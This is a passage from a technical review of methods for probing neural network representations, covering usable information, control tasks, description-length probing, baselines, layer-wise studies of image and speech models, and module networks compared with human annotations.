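| Intended: (c1, c2) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Swapped: (c2, c1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Shifted: (c1 + 1, c2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Collapsed: (c1 + c2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

A probe that receives both numbers reaches zero loss on the swapped and shifted encoders, because it learns where c1 is and which values stand for 0 and 1. On the collapsed encoder, an output of 0 or 2 determines c1, but an output of 1 occurs half the time and leaves both values of c1 equally likely, so the probe's average loss is 0.5 bits.

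Giving the probe only z1 reveals the swap, because z1 now holds c2 and is useless for predicting c1. The shift stays hidden because the probe learns that 1 stands for 0 and 2 stands for 1. The fixed readout reveals the shift too, because it reads every output of the shifted encoder as "c1 = 1" and is right only half the time.

Retraining a probe tests whether the information is in the representation. Testing whether the encoder kept the intended format requires a fixed readout, which can fail even when the information is present.

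If the designer's rule gives probabilities, both tests can use the same scale, loss in bits. Suppose a find module outputs 0.1 for every dog and 0.9 for everything else. If that output is read as the probability of a dog, its loss is 3.32 bits on every box, while a retrained probe has a loss of zero, and the whole difference comes from the output's format. If the designer never set a rule, a researcher can train a probe before end-to-end training begins and apply it unchanged afterwards as a fixed readout.

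### Information that is present but hard to extract

Mutual information has an awkward property. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that computing something from the input can't add information about any property:

I(c; g(x)) ≤ I(c; x)

The two sides are equal if the encoder g never maps two inputs to the same output. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this practically always holds for BERT, whose outputs are long lists of real numbers. If so, BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that researchers estimating information should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation.

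A small change to the collapsed encoder has the same effect. If it outputs 1.0001 instead of 1 for the bits 10, and 2.0001 instead of 2 for 11, the sum barely changes, but a threshold at 1.00005 now separates the two values of c1 perfectly. This raises the mutual information from 0.5 bits to 1, although most probes would miss the difference and a designer would hardly count it as keeping the meaning.

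Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that mutual information was never the right target. A code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary number has the same mutual information with parts of speech as BERT's representation does, yet BERT's is far more useful. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information. Researchers have tried to quantify this in several ways.

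### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the probe to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. They define

H_V(c | z) = the lowest expected loss of any probe in V that receives z

I_V(z → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | z)

where H_V(c) is the lowest expected loss of a probe in V that receives nothing. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For the altered collapsed encoder, linear probes with unlimited weights can use the full bit. If V allows only weights up to 10, the outputs 1 and 1.0001 are practically indistinguishable, and the usable information is about 0.5 bits.

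Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle determines the plain text, so both carry the same mutual information about the topic. But no ordinary language-processing model can predict the topic from the encrypted text, so decrypting it creates usable information. An encoder can similarly create usable information about "dog" when it turns millions of pixels into a few numbers.

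A fixed readout can be thought of as a family with a single member, though it doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires V to include probes that ignore z. Including those probes prevents usable information from being negative. Without them, a fixed readout can do worse than a guess that ignores z, as with the reversed code.

The measured information depends on the choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which the researcher has to justify on other grounds. A poor choice can make the measurement misleading. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, grouped the representations of words with the same part of speech into clusters that don't overlap with those of other parts of speech. For four of the five language models they tested, 17 clusters were enough for the 17 parts of speech, so a linear probe could separate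 them. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, needed 1,487 clusters. A comparison that used only linear probes could understate what such a representation contains.

### Control tasks

Another worry is that a powerful probe learns the property by itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure this by giving the probe a second task with random labels. For parts of speech, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use that tag wherever the word occurs. Take "dogs", which is a verb in "The sailor dogs the hatch" and a noun in "He chases the dogs", two examples from Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. In the control task it might count as an adverb in both. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering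 its arbitrary tag. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account. On the lower layer, a linear probe found the right part of speech for 97.2% of words and the right control tag for 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

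Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the lower layer than on the upper one (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the upper layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the lower layer, which helps a probe on both tasks.

The control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe, which is a weakness of the measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the representation lacks the information needed to predict them.

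Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table from words to tags, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language consists partly of having memorised facts about words.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a language model's written reasoning. It uses probes to predict which internal states from that reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states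 at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, on average by 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach a low loss. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the representations, in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe, each label takes −log₂ q(c | z) bits to send, which is exactly the cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to convey it.

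They count this cost in two ways. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

codelength = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(labels of block i + 1 | their representations)

Here q_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well. Their cost is the KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training, β, and a distribution α that both sides agreed on beforehand:

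codelength = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ q(c | z)]

The following invented figures for a balanced binary property show how the online code works. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode, and the middle columns give the loss per label on the later blocks.

| Representation | Labels 101–200 | Labels 201–400 | Labels 401–800 | Codelength for 800 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 160 bits |
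| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 330 bits |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 310 bits |

Probes trained on representations A and B reach the same final held-out loss of 0.05 bits, but the code for B is twice as long because the probe learns from B more slowly.

On real data, codelength distinguished tasks and layers more reliably than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3%) than on the true parts of speech (93.7%). The variational code, however, took 267,000 bits for the control tags and 163,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the probe's random starting weights, while their codelengths stayed clearly separated.

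Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on the size of the dataset. In the table, C has a shorter code than B. If Alice sends another 800 labels at the same final losses, B needs 370 bits in total and C needs 550, so the order reverses. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. With a target of 0.2 bits, A needs 100 labels, B needs between 200 and 400, and C never reaches it. They also propose a measure that adds up only the loss above the target. Both methods require choosing a target, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that description length still requires choosing a family of probes.

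### Baselines

A probe's score also needs comparison with what the researcher could have predicted without the trained network. The held-out bound already includes the simplest baseline, H(c), which is the loss of someone who knows only how common each label is. A stronger baseline is a probe trained on some simple description b of the input. Pimentel and colleagues subtract one loss from the other:

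gain = loss with b − loss with z

For English parts of speech, the entropy was 3.61 bits. The probe's loss was 0.39 bits with word vectors that ignore context and 0.23 bits with BERT, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the entropy. In Basque, the gain was −0.06 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's representation determines the word, so this figure reflects imperfectly trained probes. Pimentel and colleagues proposed this comparison as an alternative to control tasks, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two are equivalent as long as the control is random.

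Subtraction can undervalue a representation that complements the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the bit c2, and the collapsed encoder supplies c1 + c2. To predict c1, a probe has a loss of 1 bit with the baseline and 0.5 bits with the encoder's output, so the gain is 0.5 bits. But with both it can subtract c2 from the sum and reach zero loss. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing:

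conditional gain = loss with b − loss with b and z together

Here the conditional gain is 1 bit. When they applied conditional probing to ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline, the comparison between layers changed. Usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by conditional probing. About half of the apparent decline was therefore in information that the word vectors already supplied.

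Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is the score a probe reaches from simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to read the board from the network's representations. A probe that classified each square as black, white or empty scored 74%. Garg reached 80% from a list of who had placed each disc, without working out any flips, so the share recovered was −30%. A probe that classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the range. Someone who expected the network to encode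 colours would have missed that it encodes the board by whose discs they are.

Other published results fared worse. Probes had predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's representations with 94–98% accuracy. Other researchers had generated the conversations specifically to reveal these attributes, and Garg reached 92–98% accuracy from short sequences of words in them. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

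When the test data change, the ceiling can change along with the probe's score. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a different kind of test data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the data contained less information about that quantity. The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest that the representation had deteriorated, but the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The share recovered comes out too high if either the floor or the ceiling is set too low, and the floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses.

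A randomly weighted network of the same design is another useful baseline. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. A probe on the lower of these layers identified 95.7% of parts of speech, against 97.8% with the trained network. The online code was 462,000 bits long with word vectors alone, 294,000 with the random layer and 192,000 with the trained one. Even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, so part of a probe's success does not depend on training those layers. The trained network did not always give a shorter code. For deciding whether two phrases referred to the same thing, the variational code for the upper layer was slightly shorter with random weights, although the online code was longer.

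*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning this comparison into a formal statistical test. For probes, such a test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. For a network trained end to end, the encoder before that training is another natural baseline. A higher probe loss after training would suggest that training removed information or made it harder to extract.

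Baselines have sampling error too. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether language models had seen particular test questions during training, and corrected the probes' accuracy with an estimated baseline. In four cases, the baseline alone varied more between random splits of the data than the significance test had assumed the whole result would. Including this variation raised one finding's p-value from 0.0075, which would normally count as significant, to 0.0745.

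### How much data a probe needs

Learning theory offers a guarantee for the size of the training set. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use a standard bound for a family of |F| possible probes. If n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best probe on the training set comes within

√(2 · ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

of the accuracy of the best probe in the family. For a representation of 4,096 numbers and a margin of 5 percentage points, they arrive at about 40,000 examples. This figure seems to rest on a slip. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights, and they multiply the 2³² values that each weight can take by 4,097, whereas the number of combinations is 2³² to the power of 4,097. With that number, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. Probes often work well with far fewer, so the bound is too pessimistic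 to settle how large a dataset should be.

Their advice on comparing two probes, which doesn't depend on this figure, is to run both on a small pilot set and check whether the test set is large enough to detect the difference. They use McNemar's test, which counts only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on 1,000 boxes, only the first probe is right about 40 and only the second is right about 20. The test statistic is (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7, above the usual threshold of 3.84. With 100 boxes and counts of 4 and 2, it would be 0.67, and the same difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

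The effect of the training set's size can itself be informative. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, criticise usable information for ignoring it, because the definition of H_V assumes that someone has already found the best probe in the family. They define the information available after N labelled examples as

I_N(z → c) = loss without z after N examples − loss with z after N examples

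and plot it against N. It can be negative, because a probe with few examples and a long list of numbers picks up accidental patterns. With very little data, BERT's representation made predictions of grammar worse than simply using the frequencies of the labels. As N grows, the curve approaches the usable information for that family of probes.

Finally, training the same probe again can change the result. Zhou and Srikumar found that a classifier's accuracy at identifying the meanings of prepositions varied by up to about 8% between training runs on the same representation. If a probe's score falls by a few points after end-to-end training, a researcher would need several runs of the probe from before and after that training to tell whether the encoder had changed what it represents.

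## Observation: probing networks trained end to end, layer by layer

Many probing studies examine networks whose inner layers had no training targets of their own. These studies can test whether a property is present in a layer, and how that changes with depth or further training. They can't test whether the property is represented as intended, because no designer specified how the layer should represent it.

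### Image classifiers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe on every layer of several image classifiers to predict the same labels as the network. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 blocks of layers. They averaged each channel of a layer over the whole picture, so the probe received one number per channel.

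| Position of the probe | Channels | Probe error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth. Later probes had more input features, which may explain some of the improvement. But the number of channels stayed the same between blocks 8 and 13, and the error still fell by 26 points.

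A linear probe can use more of the information about the label at deeper layers, even though those layers can't add any. The loss directly rewards linear separability only in the last layer, where the network's own linear classifier takes the representation as input. Alain and Bengio describe any linear separability before that as a by-product.

Some of this separability doesn't require training, as with ELMo's random layers. On handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a network whose weights were still random. These results concern only whether information about the final label is present, and don't show whether any layer represents an intermediate concept such as "has fur".

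### Speech sounds in speech recognisers

Speech recognition is a better test because older systems had an explicit intermediate stage, in which an acoustic model predicted phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A pronunciation dictionary linked phonemes to words, and a language model helped choose between possible sentences. Engineers trained these parts separately. An end-to-end recogniser learns to turn sound directly into letters, so researchers can check whether something like the phoneme stage forms by itself.

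Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, probed DeepSpeech2, a network trained on 1,000 hours of read English. It has two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring moments and frequencies, followed by seven recurrent layers, which pass information along the recording in both directions. For each frame, a short slice of sound, it outputs a character or a blank. Its loss, CTC, adds up the probabilities of all frame-by-frame outputs that give the right text after merging repeats and deleting blanks. For the word "cat", for example, "ccat_" and "_caat" both count as correct, where "_" is a blank.

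They ran the network on TIMIT, a set of recordings with hand-marked boundaries between speech sounds. A probe with one hidden layer of 500 units then classified each frame as one of 60 sounds. Always guessing the most common sound gives an accuracy of 7.25%.

The sounds were easier to predict from the first convolutional layer than from the raw input, but accuracy dropped sharply at the second. It then rose to 33.67% at the fifth recurrent layer and fell again in the last two. None of the recurrent layers did as well as the input or the first convolutional layer. So if a phoneme stage had formed in the recurrent layers, this probe could not predict phonemes from it more accurately than from the input. Affricates, such as the "ch" in "chip", were an exception, and were easier to identify from the fifth recurrent layer.

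Part of the drop occurs because each convolutional layer halves the number of frames, so a frame in a later layer can span two sounds. When Belinkov and Glass ran the layers without this reduction, the drops were smaller but the overall pattern remained.

They suggest that the top layers lose phonemes because spelling depends on a wider context. To write "bought", for instance, a network must produce a silent "g". A smaller version of DeepSpeech2, with five recurrent layers, fits this explanation. It made more mistakes transcribing words (15% against 12%), but its best recurrent layer reached 37.77% on speech sounds, compared with 33.67% in the larger network.

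One reviewer of the paper offered a different explanation in the conference's published reviews (NIPS, 2017). Networks trained with CTC can delay their outputs, so the information about a sound may appear a few frames after the sound itself. A probe that sees only the sound's own frame would miss it. Such a delay is a recoding in time, and the CTC loss allows it because it accepts many alignments between frames and letters.

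An appendix to the paper reports a test of whether delay explains the loss, in which the probe received a window of neighbouring frames. The window raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Accuracy still fell in the top layers, though somewhat less than without the window, so delay seems to account for only part of the loss.

Another reviewer doubted that accuracy on speech sounds is a good measure of a representation's quality. The two versions of DeepSpeech2 support this doubt, since speech sounds were harder to read from the version that transcribed better. But this accuracy is still relevant to whether a phoneme stage exists.

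Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the experiment on two English datasets and one Arabic one, and found the same pattern across layers in all three. They also tested possible reasons for the drop at the top. If the last layer represents letters instead of sounds, then a probe for letters should lose less accuracy there than a probe for phonemes. It did, but not by much:

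| Relative drop in accuracy at the last recurrent layer | Phonemes | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English talks | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| English audiobooks | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Arabic broadcasts | 12.9% | 10.6% |

They then trained probes to predict sounds up to three phonemes before or after the current frame. If the last layer only represented sounds with a delay, probes on that layer should predict earlier sounds well. But for Arabic, their accuracy on earlier sounds still dropped by 14%. A shift toward letters and a delay therefore don't fully explain why the last layer loses phoneme information.

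The best layer for identifying phonemes also varies between kinds of network. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) probed 24 speech encoders and found that phoneme information peaked at about half of the network's depth in Transformers but within the first quarter in Conformers, which add convolutions. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) found that accuracy in Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser, kept improving up to about 85% of the depth. Earlier researchers had reported a plateau in another recogniser, Whisper, but the paper's probes did not reproduce it in either model. A profile from a single study may therefore depend on the data and the probe as well as on the network.

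End-to-end training doesn't always remove information that the final answer doesn't need. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, trained a model to turn a recogniser's internal representations back into speech. In the speech from deeper layers, background noise and differences between speakers gradually disappeared. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), however, found that a linear probe's accuracy at identifying seven speaking styles rose from about 51% at Whisper's first layer to 83% at its last (chance is 14%). Whisper's representations of the different styles were nearly identical by a standard similarity score.

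These speech studies give evidence about whether information is present in a recogniser, but none of them tests whether the recogniser uses the phonemes that a probe can read from it.

### Training every layer on the final answer

One way to learn what end-to-end training preserves is to compare it with a method that gives every layer its own loss. Locally supervised training divides the network into modules and attaches a small classifier to each. Each module learns to predict the final label, and no gradient passes back to the previous module.

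Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, trained a 32-layer image classifier in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The more modules they divided it into, the worse it became:

| Number of modules | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

Linear probes predicted the label much more accurately after the first module or two of these networks than at the same depth in the end-to-end network. Later modules improved probe accuracy only slightly, while accuracy in the end-to-end network kept rising with depth and eventually became higher.

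To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer retained. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the layer, and a larger convolutional network to predict the label from it. In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually with depth, but information about the label stayed level. In the divided networks, both fell sharply in the first few modules. An early layer can therefore score higher on a linear probe while containing less information about the label.

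*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) uses a small example to show how this can happen. Each input is a point on a plane. One class lies at distance 3 from the centre, mostly on the right, and the other lies at distance 1, mostly on the left. The distance determines the class exactly, but a single linear layer can't compute the distance.

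Suppose the first layer is linear and is trained through its own linear classifier. The classifier can separate left from right, which gives the correct answer for most points. The vertical coordinate doesn't help it because the points are symmetric above and below the centre, so a penalty on large weights shrinks the vertical weights to zero. A point slightly to the right of the centre could then belong to either class, and no later layer can recover the distance needed to tell which. In end-to-end training, later layers can combine both coordinates, so minimizing the final loss favours keeping both in the first layer's output.

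A retraining experiment suggests that real networks lose information in a similar way. Sakamoto and Sato trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and reached 94.8% accuracy end to end, but 89.9% layer by layer. When they kept the early layers of the layer-by-layer network and retrained all the later ones together, accuracy rose only to 90.8%, so most of the gap seems to come from information the early layers had discarded.

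Sakamoto and Sato also tracked how strongly each layer depended on the picture and on the label, using a score called HSIC that is easier to estimate than mutual information. In an 18-layer network trained end to end, both scores fell in the middle layers during training, but the layers near the output kept a strong dependence on the label. With layer-wise training, both scores fell near the output too. They conclude that end-to-end training lets layers take on different roles. The lower scores in the middle layers don't necessarily mean that label information was lost there, since any that reaches the output must have passed through them.

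The choice of local target makes a large difference. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, trained modules separately without labels, with each one optimized to produce representations that predict those of nearby patches of the same picture. On STL-10, another set of small pictures, a linear classifier on the final representation scored 81.9%, compared with 80.5% when they trained the whole network end to end on a similar objective. With labels as the target, separate training scored 65.2% and end-to-end training 71.4%. Wang and colleagues also came close to end-to-end accuracy by adding a local reward for reconstructing the picture.

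But preserving information isn't enough. When Sakamoto and Sato added a term that rewarded each layer for depending on the picture, the dependence rose and the accuracy fell. A layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying it, without bringing the network closer to an answer.

These comparisons concern whether layers contain information about the picture and the final label, so they are not evidence against training a layer on its own intended concept. In the black-dog example, suppose a designer attached a counter directly to the find module and trained it on the number of black dogs. This would reward find for the output 1, 1, 0, 0, which leaves out the brown dog. Labels for dogs would instead reward 1, 1, 1, 0, the output the filter module is supposed to receive. An early module trained to predict the final label has to do the whole task with a few layers, while one trained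 on a concept label only has to do its own step.

Training only on concept labels can still cause a loss of information. A find module trained only on dog labels is not trained to preserve the dogs' colours. This does no harm if the filter module also receives the picture, but it would if filter received only find's output. Adding the final loss, as in the sum L_Y + λ · L_C that Koh and colleagues minimise, favours an encoder that keeps whatever else the answer requires, but it can also favour one that keeps this information hidden in the concept values.

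### Language models before and after further training

Developers often train a finished language model further on a narrower goal, which allows another kind of comparison. A probe fitted to the original model can be applied unchanged to the later one to check whether information is still represented in the same place. However, that place was determined by earlier training, not by a designer.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared how well fixed and refitted probes detect harmful requests. The 450 training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words appeared in both classes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning texts written by a stronger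 model.

In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, had been between 0.878 and 0.931, and it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. New probes did slightly better than the old ones. A linear probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so a representation can rotate considerably without making it fail. In these models, the information remained present and largely along the direction the old probe measured.

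What the probes detected is less certain. On a separate set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

A fixed probe fared worse in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for writing code. Each prompt in their memory test pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one person's task. The reward did not depend on this test. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe that reads the correct task from the model's internal state.

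| Probe | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted once, before training | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 |

Refitting the probe recovered about half of the loss, so at least some of the information had moved to where the old probe could no longer read it. The remaining information may have been lost or become harder to extract linearly. This part is uncertain because another measurement in the same paper showed no clear trend for refitted probes during this training.

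Further training can also make a property easier to decode without any labels for it. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes both pictures and text to cross a frozen lake while avoiding holes. Its success rate rose from 16% to 78%. They probed it for the number of holes in the picture, which was not part of the reward. Probe accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% in the part that processes the picture, but rose from 81% to 92% in a middle layer of the language model. They also increased the model's attention to the picture by hand, which gives some evidence about whether the model uses this information.

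In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information that new training data no longer require. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, they still represented it like its permitted synonyms and correctly predicted what came next. Because these predictions relied on understanding the deleted expansions, the models were still using that information as well as retaining it.

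That ability disappeared only after fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. The timing suggests random drift. Updates in a consistent direction move the weights in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps, whereas random updates partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the learning rate is tripled, a given change should therefore take a third as many steps when the updates are consistent and a ninth as many when they are random. Luo and colleagues found the consistent pattern in the models' output and the random pattern in their representations.

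The recoding argument gives reason to expect such drift. Luo and colleagues obtained a similar separation with a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. In the artificial grammar, a penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve the old representations without slowing the change in output.

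## Comparing intermediate outputs with human annotations and known algorithms

In some networks, unlike most that researchers have probed, the designer specifies what an intermediate output should represent, and human annotators or a program can supply the correct value for each input. Researchers can then interpret the intermediate output by the designer's rule and compare it with the correct value, without training a probe. This tests whether the network encodes information as the designer intended.

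### Modules for pictures

Subramanian and colleagues ran a test of this kind on neural module networks, which earlier researchers had mostly judged by looking at a few examples. In the image task, NLVR2, a network receives two photographs and a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true of them. The network was given a ready-made program for each sentence, so parsing errors could not affect the result. For "all the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the numbers are equal.

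Four kinds of trainable module select boxes in the pictures: find, filter, with-relation and relocate. With-relation keeps objects with a certain relation to others, and relocate moves from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. Experts drew the correct boxes for each of these steps in 536 examples.

The network's object detector proposes its own boxes, which rarely coincide exactly with the experts' boxes, so two boxes count as matching if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above one half. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an annotated box, recall is the share of annotated boxes that match a selected one, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If find[dogs] selects two black dogs and misses a brown one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8.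 A much lower F1 therefore indicates a larger departure from the annotations than missing one dog out of three.

The table gives task accuracy and the modules' average F1. F1 can't exceed 0.89 because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

| Network | Task accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Counter that adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
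| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph counter, pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The flexible counter multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes them through further trainable layers. The modular network is built on LXMERT, a pre-trained image-and-language network that reached 71.7% accuracy without any modules. With the flexible counter, the modular network was almost as accurate, but its modules' outputs were mostly wrong. In one example, the `find` module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and the counter still correctly returned three. In LXMERT, each box's features can depend on the sentence, so they may already have contained the information the counter needed.

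The other two counters don't receive the visual features. Adding up the probabilities gives the earlier modules direct feedback, but it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. The graph counter, which has fewer than 300 weights, learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. Restricting the counter raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 without any labels for the intermediate steps.

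Context in the word vectors causes a different problem. In one picture, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because its vector for "llamas" also reflected the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence, and none of the llamas was eating. Subramanian and colleagues therefore computed each module's word vectors from only the words meant for that module. With this change, find[llamas] selected the llamas. Over all examples, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

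Subramanian and colleagues pre-trained the modules on a separate set of questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which they could label the boxes automatically. The modules received no such labels during the later training on NLVR2, so some of the benefit of pre-training remained after training on the final answer. The researchers don't report the modules' scores immediately after pre-training, which would show how much of the benefit the later training removed.

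The best network reached only about half of the ceiling. Part of the shortfall comes from mistakes in recognising objects rather than a change of meaning. The find module's average F1 was 0.71 for dogs, which are common in these pictures, but 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins.

The size of the gap between networks also depends on how one averages. The best network scored higher than the one with the flexible counter under three other scoring methods, but by varying margins:

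| Scoring method | Flexible counter | Best network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Average over uses of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Average over examples, near misses not counted as errors | 0.25 | 0.62 |

All four methods apply the designer's fixed threshold of one half to read the outputs. The scores therefore show that end-to-end training did not produce the intended outputs, but they do not measure how much information about the objects those outputs contain.

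Some module networks have produced intermediate outputs closer to their intended meaning. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes one that Liu and colleagues modified to mark the region of a picture that a phrase refers to. All of its modules have the same output format, so the researchers could apply the last module, which draws the region, to the output of any earlier one. Most of the intermediate regions were as intended, but one module had become a preprocessing step for the others.

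### Modules for text

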